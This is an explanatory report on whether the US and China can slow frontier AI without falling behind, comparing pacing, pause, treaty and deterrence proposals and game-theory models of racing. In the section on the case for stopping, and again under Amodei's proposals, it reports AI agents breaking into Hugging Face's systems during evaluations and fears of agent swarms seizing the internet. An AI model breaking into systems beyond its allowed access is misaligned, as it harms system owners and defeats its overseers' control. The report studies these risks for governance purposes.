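# Between racing on AI and being left behind: whether a third path is feasible and what governance it would need

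## What racing, falling behind and a third path mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that would otherwise take human thought, such as writing programs, summarising medical records or breaking into a computer network. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the most capable systems, and both countries' governments see these systems as a source of wealth and power. Politicians and executives often present this as a choice between racing and falling behind. A third path is any strategy that gives up some speed in AI without accepting a lasting loss of position to rivals. For example, two countries might slow down together, or one country might adopt AI widely and leave the expensive work of inventing it to others. People disagree about whether such a path exists, partly because they use "race" and "behind" to mean different things.

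### Races to build and races to use

A race is a contest in which each side speeds up, or cuts safety effort, because it expects its rival to gain by arriving first. Two firms that improve their products quickly because customers pay for it are competing but not racing. A race begins when, for example, one of them skips a month of testing because the other is about to release. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a narrower definition, in which the goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. They also think a race needs a finishing line, so countries cannot race on GDP. For AI, the supposed line is a "decisive strategic advantage", a technological lead large enough for one actor to dominate all the others.

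Max Scott, in *Beyond the Space Race*, doubts that the AI race has a finish line. Researchers disagree about what AGI is, and each system builds on the one before, so there may be no moment like the moon landing when someone has won. If so, falling behind would be temporary.

The frontier is the most capable AI systems at a given time, whether or not their makers have released them. Racing to develop AI means advancing the frontier faster than a rival does. Racing to deploy it means putting existing systems to use in factories, hospitals and armies. The United States and China differ in emphasis. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes American companies as attempting moonshots at AGI and China as caring more about practical applications. In November 2026, China's state planning agency said that it would let applications drive innovation, with mining,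 work at height and disaster rescue among the priorities, according to *11月全球AI发展盘点* (2026), a monthly round-up by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. An agreement to slow development could leave this deployment unaffected. The contrast between the two countries is only partial, since Chinese firms also produce many competitive models.

Competition between firms also differs from competition between states, because firms have a government above them. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on the subject in a personal capacity, points out that a national regulator could forbid the next step in development until a neutral assessor certifies it as safe, much as aviation authorities certify aircraft without building any. No body holds that power over Washington and Beijing. The two contests are still linked, because people use fear of a foreign rival to argue against rules at home.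 In September 2026 the US House Speaker, Mike Johnson, said that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies can regulate themselves. Qi (2026) relayed these remarks from Reuters in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

In late 2026, most of the competition at the frontier of AI is among three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though Meta and xAI also build large models. China has many challengers, including Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot. In such a race, the leader is the side with the more capable AI, the follower is the side behind it, and the lead is the time the follower would need to reach the leader's present capability. The forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief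 executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

Ordinary users may barely notice such a gap. On Arena, a site where people vote between models without seeing their names, Google's best model scored 1527 in mid-November and the best Chinese model, in 22nd place, scored 1488, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). Under the usual formula for such scores, a 39-point lead means that voters would prefer Google's model about 56% of the time. The votes measure taste more than ability, and they cover only released models.

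### Being left behind

For a defence ministry, being left behind means losing military security, because a rival with better AI might defeat or coerce the country. People who fear this usually understate how unclear the path is from a modest advantage in models to domination. In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026) asks on which capabilities a country must lead, by how much and for how long. He also questions leaving manufacturing, energy and alliances out of the assessment.

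Companies worry instead about losing market share, and a leader has reason to fear losing it to a follower. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge two Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, capable of many of the tasks that took Anthropic's annualised revenue past $65 billion. Both are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run the trained model. A company can have the most capable model and still lose its profit margin to a cheaper one that is good enough.

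Most of the world's countries will never build a frontier model. Their risk is a lack of access to useful AI, which is easier to remedy than the other two risks. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the United Nations, concluded in November 2026 that countries can use existing systems, adapt open-weight ones or build their own, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). Access alone is not enough, because many models perform markedly worse in underrepresented languages, and users can bypass safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data, according to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a UN summary of the panel's brief.

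A country can suffer one of these losses without the others, so whether slowing down means falling behind depends on the kind of loss. For example, a slowdown at the frontier could threaten a company's revenue without affecting a farmer's access to a crop-disease model.

### The case for racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, but they carefully set out four assumptions behind it. The first is that AGI is feasible soon. The second is that whoever controls it alone gains a decisive strategic advantage, because AI that can do most labour would speed up economic growth and technological progress, and both translate into military strength. The third is that it matters enormously who gains this advantage, and the usual fear is that an authoritarian state would use it to entrench its rule permanently. The fourth is that some rival is already racing or soon will be. Anyone who accepts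 all four will think a slowdown helps that rival.

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, makes the argument more urgent. *The AI danger that matters most?*, a Washington Post column by Marc Thiessen (2026), quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence firm Anduril, who compares the AI race with the Cold War. Brose says that if the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles, the United States could have caught up by building more of them. In AI, the side that falls behind must build its next system with inferior tools, so its lag grows, and Brose thinks the lead may be one "that is never recoverable". Brose acknowledges the dangers and thinks the country should be as careful as humanly possible without slowing down.

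Supporters of racing also argue that slowing frontier AI development could slow research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as their designers and users intend. Researchers may learn most about alignment from the most capable models, which can also do some of the research. They add that a slowdown would postpone the medical cures and economic growth that AGI might bring.

The argument for racing is weak because it depends heavily on all four assumptions. A loser can catch up if the advantage is temporary, and there is nobody to beat if no rival is set on racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country's own racing makes its opponents more likely to race. Still, the pressure is real, and people inside the industry feel it. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country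 is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing the whole frontier.

### The case for stopping

Supporters of stopping argue that making a powerful system safe takes research, and that if the next system arrives before that research is done, nobody can count on controlling it. With superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, a single failure could kill or disempower everyone, including the winners of the race. It would then make no difference which country had built the system. Carlsmith, who favours restraint but not an indefinite shutdown, tells people who accept that such scenarios are realistic but still refuse to slow down that, in those scenarios, "our plan is to die".

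Events in 2026 added evidence for this case. That summer AI agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps on their own, broke into the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face while OpenAI was evaluating the agents. The UN panel examined the breach in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) and found that safeguards are not keeping pace with capabilities, and that stopping one incident gives no assurance about more capable agents. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find the uncertainty reassuring.

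Eli Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States probably cannot gain enough time by acting alone. Lifland's group would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer is serious, and then negotiate. If China proved determined to race regardless, they would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Carlsmith reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer those who think effort on this scale is impossible by pointing to the Second World War, for which the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about six trillion of today's dollars.

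In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects stopping as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and safe AI seems possible. Yet Amodei does want to slow down, partly for fear that recursive self-improvement could move too fast for anyone to control the result. Brose draws the opposite conclusion from the same process, expecting it to make a lead permanent. Both could be right about its effects, which is why the middle ground is worth examining.

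### Strategies in between

A pause is a complete but temporary stop to a defined kind of AI training, research or release. Pacing is deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capabilities without stopping it. Either can be part of a third path, provided that whoever pauses or slows down does not fall permanently behind.

Some strategies need only one actor. A company can build carefully while it competes. Anthropic, for example, lets embedded evaluators see its training; these are outside safety assessors with continuing, employee-like access inside an AI company. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls the hoped-for result a race to the top, in which rivals copy good practice to win customers and staff. A leader can also use its lead for safety work, but only for as long as the lead lasts. A company six months ahead might use three of those months for testing and still release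 first. Avi Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the United States has a larger lead to use than a count of months suggests, because its real edge over China is having about nine times as much compute. Compute is the computing power that trains and runs AI, chiefly specialised chips in data centres.

Other strategies need rivals to act together. Firms can agree on common standards, as six AI companies did in September 2026 when they signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord places little restraint on speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Rival states can also agree with each other, for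 example to cap the compute in any one training run and admit inspectors to large data centres. They can go further and set up a joint project, pooling their chips and researchers in a single laboratory. Carlsmith worries most that this would concentrate power in whoever runs the project.

Under mutual deterrence, which needs no signed agreement, each state lets the others know that it would sabotage any project that looked close to giving one of them dominance, perhaps with a cyberattack on the data centre. Carlsmith finds this dangerously unstable because it works only while nobody has a good defence against sabotage. Adoption without leading differs from all the other options because it does not concern frontier development. A health ministry, for example, might rent compute and use local records to adapt an open-weight model to its national language.

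Dropping out of the race altogether is not a third path. A company might do so on principle and publish safety research for everyone's benefit, but it would still fall behind, which a third path is meant to avoid.

### Four tests of feasibility

Calling a strategy feasible can mean four things, and arguments often slide from one to another.

The first test is whether the strategy reduces risk enough to justify the harm it does, since delay does harm even when everybody complies. Carlsmith's rough calculation starts with the 0.75% of people who die each year, about 60 million out of 8 billion, and adds a guess that civilisation faces a 0.1% yearly risk of some catastrophe unrelated to AI. Assuming safe superintelligence would eliminate both, another year of waiting is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of an AI catastrophe by about 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight one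 gives to future generations. Carlsmith thinks that would be easy to achieve for several years, though perhaps not for decades. The figures are crude, but they show why the speed of safety research matters as much as the size of the danger.

The second test is stability against defection, especially breakout, in which one party leaves or cheats on an agreement and races ahead before the others can respond. The third test is verification, meaning whether each party can check that the others are keeping the agreement. Without it, even two willing governments may refuse to sign, because each suspects that the other has already cheated. That suspicion is the core of the objection that *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, raises to a coordinated slowdown. The last test is political consent, meaning whether legislatures, voters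 and the companies themselves would accept the strategy and keep accepting it after an election.

A plan can pass one test easily and fail another. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. It needed no rival's consent, and there was no agreement for anyone to break. Yet Lifland's group estimates that the postponement delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, largely because the company's other research continues in the meantime. Amodei, who compares the six weeks with a commercial lead of a few months, calls them very substantial. The postponement may still be worthwhile because of the security work Anthropic plans to do during it, but as a way to give the world more time it does poorly on the first test. A ten-year halt by the United States and China would give the world far more time, but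 it would need inspectors in both countries and the consent of several successive governments.

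## The plans that have been proposed

The plans for slowing AI differ in whom they bind, what they slow, what starts and ends the slowdown, what happens to a party that cheats, and what the side that is behind gets for agreeing. The mildest would hold back a few American companies for a year or two. The strictest would stop large training runs everywhere, possibly for decades.

### The Pacing the Frontier letter

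In a July 2026 letter, employees of frontier AI companies requested a plan more than they proposed one. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signers wanted tools for a slowdown only in case one became necessary, and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They worried that some companies may be close to fully automating AI research, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #78*.

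The letter matters mostly because of who signed it. By 2 August, 1,324 people had signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026). Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, also lists Amodei, several of Anthropic's other founders and OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain. Slowing AI development would slow their own work. Their difficulty is the one in the title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would do better if all held back, but each does better still by carrying on. The signers turned to the government because it can bind all the American companies at once.

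In *How to pace the US frontier*, written about a week after the letter, the AI Futures Project argues that the US government could require a slowdown today without waiting for new tools, though preparation would make it cheaper and more effective. It suggests four kinds of rule. The simplest would stop companies from improving their models for a time by making them spend all their compute on serving customers with existing ones. Another would set minimum shares of compute, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave about 5% for making models more capable.

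Companies would have to publish nearly everything that came out of the safety share. Regulators cannot easily tell safety research from capabilities work, but under this rule they would not have to, because a company that passed off capabilities work as safety research would be paying for results it then had to share with its competitors.

A third kind of rule would let companies use an AI model in their own research only after a delay, perhaps nine months from the end of its training. The most ambitious rule would cap each company's chance of causing a catastrophe, as estimated by outside assessors with access inside the company. To illustrate, the group supposes that AI development at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that this last kind of rule could cut the chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. The numbers are only an example,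 but the risk that remains when the United States acts alone is still high, which helps explain why the group would prefer a deal with China.

### Amodei's three steps

In September 2026 Amodei proposed a sequence of commitments based on the idea of pacing. Amodei wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and wants outsiders to confirm that they have.

The first step is for every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators from an organisation such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff in a similar way. Anthropic committed to this step unilaterally and asked governments to require it of its rivals.

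In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support because some such agreements between competitors are legally difficult. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, above all China, as far as possible and where each side can check the other. The steps need not come in this order, and Amodei expects some to be much harder than others.

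The least ambitious agreement with China would ban narrow dangerous uses of AI, and the most ambitious would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. A ban on narrow uses would slow neither side much, so the two governments might sign one fairly soon despite their mutual suspicion. A speed limit would restrict the process that each fears the other will exploit, and neither would accept it without good verification. Amodei would also keep American export controls on chips, so China would get a slower rival and a safer world but no help in catching up.

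Amodei has two reasons for wanting to slow down now. AI began doing much more of the work of building its successors around the summer of 2026, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face acted like what he calls a "fanatically devoted collective". He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because nobody had a good idea of what to do with the extra time. The models of that time were too weak to seriously deceive anyone, so studying them could teach researchers little about alignment. He thinks current models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two with them before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

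It is not clear where the year or two would come from. In a passage that Bauschard quotes and disputes, Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead over Chinese projects. That lead is perhaps 6 to 12 months, so slowing down at home would use all of it and gain at most a year, the low end of what he wants. Any further time would require China to slow down too, which is the step he has least influence over.

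### Too weak, or a gift to China

The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's essay the day it appeared (Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*). According to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, neither Washington nor Beijing joined them, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had come out against slowing down two days before the essay appeared.

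Some critics think pacing is far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. Häggström first took Amodei to be proposing a slowdown to 50 km/h, though in Häggström's view the only safe option is to stop the car. After Anthropic offered in November to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on more capable ones, Häggström changed the figure to 85 km/h. If AI needs six more generations of models to reach the dangerous level, as Häggström assumes for the sake of argument, the waits would total 84 days.

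Amodei describes the 84-day wait as an experiment and a first small step, so it is not his final proposal. The disagreement about stopping is harder to resolve. Häggström's driving metaphor leaves out competitors, who are one of Amodei's main reasons for not stopping.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomes the warning about commercial pressure but asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all. Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company benefits if all the companies agree to keep their current positions. Amodei can answer that outside evaluators would do the checking, and that he has asked for laws and proposed five principles for what they should contain. That answers Karpf only if legislators, not the companies, decide what pace is too fast.

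Others object that any slowdown hands the lead to China. The AI Futures Project replies that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. Chinese developers partly depend on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one, and they might also steal American algorithms or models. If the American frontier advanced more slowly, they would have less to copy. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* adds that the American advantage in compute is growing. These are good replies to the claim that a month of extra testing would lose the race, but they are weaker when the proposal is a halt of several years. Chinese companies also make progress without copying, and American chips do not train better models while they stand idle or serve customers.

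Bauschard worries about the opposite danger, that the United States might pull far ahead. If Beijing believed that American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects before the advantage became permanent. Amodei regards an American lead as a margin of safety, but China could see it as a sign that its time to act is running out. The lead could also make China less willing to sign any agreement that locked it in. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks that China will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently second, and that the United States must therefore be ready to use the threat of throttling China to get a mutual deal.

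### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project worked out a deal with China in much more detail in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a long scenario published in 2026. It presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction, though it thinks the plan plausible enough to aim for. In the story, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The plan begins with the United States and China agreeing to pause research on AI capabilities and to get the rest of the world to join. Each country publicly declares its computing infrastructure. All new training runs then stop, while people go on using existing models. Inspectors only have to check that the chips are running existing models and not training new ones, which is simpler than judging whether a particular training run is dangerous.

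After long negotiations, training resumes under a regime called Total Research Transparency. Frontier companies publish their algorithms and let outsiders use and examine their models. Each government can then see what the other's researchers are doing, and if something alarms it, the two can discuss a ban. The companies do not publish the trained models, because a secret project could use one to do its research and anyone could remove its safeguards.

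From then on, AI improves mostly because the world builds more data centres, while the two governments hold back better algorithms. They favour growth in computing power because a government can switch off or destroy a data centre but cannot make researchers forget an idea. More computing power also means more capable AI to help with alignment research.

To make defection reversible, the plan relies on a scheme called Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. China builds its new data centres in Canada and America builds its own in Mongolia, so that each country's are where its rival could most easily reach them. Both hosts receive payments, jobs and a share of the new AI economy. If the deal collapses, America and Canada move to seize the Chinese data centres, and China destroys its chips before America can take them. The same happens in Mongolia with the roles reversed, so neither side can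 race ahead with the computing power it built up under the agreement.

The United States also pays its people a Citizen's Dividend as AI takes over their jobs. Eventually, when everyone is certain that the AI systems are aligned, people hand over control to them. This handover is the most speculative part of the scenario and appears only in an epilogue.

The group has two reasons for resuming training instead of stopping for good. The first is that treaties do not last. Its example is the START agreements on nuclear weapons, which collapsed after about thirty years. The second is that a long halt gives a secret project more time to succeed. If the race is going to restart, the group would prefer that it restart after alignment research has gained ground on capabilities.

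Tom Davidson, in an essay for the research organisation Forethought, objects that Plan A would strengthen China and doubts that mutual destruction of chips would work. China starts behind but would receive all the American algorithms and permission to build many data centres. If the deal broke down and the chips survived, the race would resume with far more computing power than before. One reader replied that good enough monitoring of compute would remove most of these difficulties. Thomas Larsen, one of the scenario's creators, accepts part of the objection. He thinks the building programme is a good idea only if rapid growth in compute brings large benefits, and if verification and the untried means of destroying the chips are both reliable.

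The scenario assumes that the American government acts in its own and the world's best interests, while China behaves as it realistically would. The group expects the leading AI companies to oppose the plan strongly. It hopes Washington would still agree, because fear of losing control of AI, or of a few people gaining too much power through it, would outweigh the companies' opposition.

A commenter on the group's announcement raised the opposite objection, that the plan would let ideas spread. If researchers published an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, it would no longer matter who controlled the big data centres. The commenter wanted legal penalties for sharing such discoveries. One of the scenario's creators replied that the plan is already meant to slow algorithmic progress, and that restricting what researchers can say would make it harder for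 the public to judge the risks. Another commenter pointed out that even if secrecy kept the algorithm to the US and Chinese governments, either could cheat by running it without the other knowing. People who worked on the scenario also disagree about this. One would rather restrict the supply of chips severely and let algorithms improve, and thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years.

### Halting progress towards superintelligence

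*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes halting frontier AI training until someone has solved alignment, which could take decades. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Under their draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that aims to include every country, because a halt by cautious countries alone would not last long. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by both countries without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years.

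The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, where FLOP is the number of arithmetic operations a run uses. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. These limits are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, about four times the proposed maximum. People could keep using existing models.

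A compute limit weakens over time, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations. The treaty therefore also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or would make cheating harder to detect. The ban is a much stronger measure than Plan A's transparency, and is close to what the critic who challenged Plan A on secrecy wanted.

Countries that stay outside would face sanctions and visa bans and lose access to chips. If these measures fail, the coalition would disrupt their projects. Countries that join would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. China would get much more, because it would sit with the United States on the council that governs the agreement, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead. They also accept that the world would forgo useful AI, that inspections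 might leak secrets, and that the agreement could enable some forms of authoritarian abuse.

The AI Futures Project's main objection is that even a well-run halt could plausibly collapse within a decade or so into another dangerous race. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, and that governments already take strict precautions against dangers hundreds of times less likely, for example in nuclear power. This argument addresses complaints about the downsides of a halt better than doubts about how long it would last. Scher and colleagues do not think the political will exists today, and they propose building up to the treaty in stages.

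The two groups' views differ less than their plans do. A halt makes more sense if the treaty is likely to last and more capable AI would not help much with alignment, and Plan A makes more sense in the opposite case. The AI Futures Project leans towards its own plan but accepts that the halt might be better.

### Deterrence without a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue for mutual deterrence. They reason that a state close to dominating the world through AI would threaten its rivals whether it controlled the system or lost control of it, so the rivals have reason to sabotage its AI projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War.

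A rival's sabotage might escalate from spying and covert tampering with training runs to cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally to bombing the data centres. This gives a state that is behind something like a veto, since it needs only the ability to do damage, not advanced AI of its own. Under the plan, ordinary development continues and the United States competes hard in chips and drones, while states cooperate to keep advanced chips and stolen models away from terrorists. To reduce the risk of accidental war, each state would make its likely responses known in advance and build its data centres far from cities.

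Deterrence requires a recognisable line, and it is hard to say when a company's steady improvement becomes a bid for dominance. A nervous government might strike too early. It might also strike too late, particularly if AI is doing the research. The *AI 2040* scenario's default forecast puts only two months between AI that outperforms the top human experts and superintelligence, so a rival would have to notice, decide and act within that time. Somebody might also find a good defence against sabotage, as Carlsmith worries. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply that they are describing a situation the great powers are already in, and that large AI projects are hard to hide and fairly easy to disrupt. That may be true of today's huge data centres, but it would stop being true if superhuman AI could run on modest hardware, which would also threaten Plan A and the compute limits in the draft treaty.

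The table sets the five proposals side by side.

| Proposal | Whom it binds | What it slows | Start and end | Response to cheating | What the follower gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing the Frontier letter | Nobody yet | Automated AI research, if necessary | Left open | Left open | Left open |
| Amodei's three steps | Companies in democracies, then China if possible | Growth of frontier capabilities | Starts now; aims to gain a year or two | Evaluators report it | A slower rival, but no advanced chips |
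| Plan A | The United States and China, then everyone | All training at first, then better algorithms | Starts with a US–China deal; superintelligence in 2040 | Each side loses its data centres abroad | American algorithms and room to build |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Every country, under US and Chinese leadership | Training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and research towards superintelligence | Starts when the treaty takes effect; ends when alignment is solved | Sanctions, then disruption | An end to the American lead |
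| Mutual deterrence | Nobody by treaty | Bids for dominance | Starts with such a bid; no fixed end | Sabotage, up to bombing | A veto over the leader |

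## Mathematical models of when rivals hold back

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A model of an AI race gives each country or company a few possible actions and assigns each outcome a number, called a payoff. Most of these numbers are guesses, so the models cannot forecast whether the United States and China will slow down. Researchers can still use them to work out which beliefs would have to change before slowing down made sense to a selfish rival, and which beliefs make no difference.

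### From a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game

In the two tables below, each of two countries either races or holds back. The first number in a cell is Country A's payoff and the second is Country B's. Only the order of the numbers matters, not their size. People who favour racing usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
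| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the real situation is closer to an assurance game, also called a stag hunt:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a country scores higher by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 2 each, although they would each get 3 if both held back. In the assurance game, a country does best by making the same choice as its rival. Both holding back and both racing are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that neither country can gain by changing only its own choice. Which equilibrium they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

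Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum change three beliefs to get from one table to the other. They think a two-sided race is more dangerous than its supporters admit, which lowers its payoff from 2 to 1. They think winning is worth less, because the loser can steal the winner's model or sabotage its data centres before the lead becomes decisive, which lowers the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3. They also think cooperation brings its own benefits, such as joint safety research and a lower risk of war, which raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5.

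The prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game because the values of winning and of cooperation change. If only the payoff for a two-sided race fell, the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, with a worse outcome when both countries race. A country thinking of breaking a truce compares racing alone with mutual restraint, so a warning about two-sided races will not stop it unless racing alone is dangerous too. If a country feared disaster so much that it thought a two-sided race was worse than its rival's victory, its payoff for that race in the assurance game would drop from 1 to below 0, and it would hold back even against a rival that raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention this possibility when discussing human extinction but leave it out of their tables.

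*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, gives a formula for whether a race between two countries is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. Being first to AGI is worth A, being second is worth B, and a careful country has a chance x, below one half, of beating a hasty one. If either country hurries, both lose c because of the added danger. Hurrying against a careful rival gains a country (0.5 − x)(A − B). The race is a prisoner's dilemma if that gain is more than c, and an assurance game if it is less.

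Suppose first place is worth 10 points, second place is worth 2 and x is 25%. By hurrying, a country raises its chance of coming first from 50% to 75%, which adds a quarter of the 8-point difference, or 2 points, to its expected score. It therefore gains from breaking a truce only if the added danger lowers that score by less than 2 points.

In this model, however, a country always hurries when its rival does, no matter how large the danger is, because the model assumes that the danger is the same whether one country hurries or both do. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two hasty countries may be more dangerous than one, and that this would change the structure of the game. They also make the optimistic assumption that both governments see the same risks and rewards.

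The game then runs for many rounds, and in each round AGI may arrive and end it. Until then, each country earns ordinary returns from its AI work. Suppose the gain from hurrying exceeds the loss by 1 point, which would make a single round a prisoner's dilemma. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any round, a truce is stable as long as careful work earns at least 0.11 points more per round than hurrying does. If the chance is 50%, careful work must earn at least a full point more. Restraint is therefore easier to agree on while AGI is distant, but Amodei thinks a slowdown is most useful shortly before the dangerous models arrive.

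### How bad a disaster has to be

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries competing to build superintelligence. Each either races or pauses to make its work safe. The probability of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. The loser therefore shares fully in the benefits when W is 0 and gets nothing when W is 1. If there is a catastrophe, both countries lose C.

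If two equally capable countries behave alike, each has a 50% chance of winning. Racing while the rival pauses multiplies a country's odds by e<sup>B</sup>, where B is the boost from racing. If B = 1, the country's odds rise from even to about 2.7 to 1, which is a 73% chance of winning.

The racer also takes on the 15% risk, which weighs against this apparently strong reason to race. Suppose the winner takes everything, so W = 1. If both countries pause, each can expect 0.5. A country that races against a paused rival can expect 0.73 × (0.85 − 0.15C), or about 0.62 − 0.11C, so pausing is better when C is above 1.11. If the rival is racing, a country that pauses has only a 27% chance of winning, so pausing is better only when C is above 3.87. When C is between those two values, the countries are in an assurance game.

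C is on the same scale as the prize, so when W is 1, a C of 1 means that a catastrophe is as much worse than defeat as victory is better than defeat. On that scale, 3.87 is not a high bar for an event that could kill everyone, including the officials who chose to race. The table applies the formulas of Roussel and colleagues to other values, keeping the rivals equal and B = 1.

| Chance that a racing winner causes a catastrophe | Winner's advantage (W) | Pausing is better against a paused rival if C is above | Pausing is better against a racing rival if C is above |
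|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 5.32 | 15.32 |
| 15% | 1 | 1.11 | 3.87 |
| 15% | 0.5 | 0.05 | 1.43 |
| 30% | 1 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

Halving the winner's advantage encourages restraint about as much as doubling the risk. Arguing that an AI lead will not bring domination, or promising to share the benefits, might therefore do as much to bring about a truce as arguing that AI is dangerous. The bottom and top rows also show why people who put the risk at 5% and people who put it at 30% talk past each other. At a 5% risk, racing against a paused rival is sensible unless a catastrophe is more than five times as bad as victory is good.

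When the rivals are unequal, the follower is harder to hold back than the leader. Suppose the leader would win 80% of the time if both behaved alike, the winner takes everything, the risk of catastrophe is 15% and the loss from a catastrophe is 2. The leader does best to pause whatever the follower does. The follower can double its chance of winning from 20% to 40% by racing while the leader is paused, and will race unless the loss from a catastrophe is at least 2.37. Roussel and colleagues call this case Subversion. It suggests that the leader's pausing is not enough to make the follower pause, and that the follower needs either a stronger fear of disaster or something in return.

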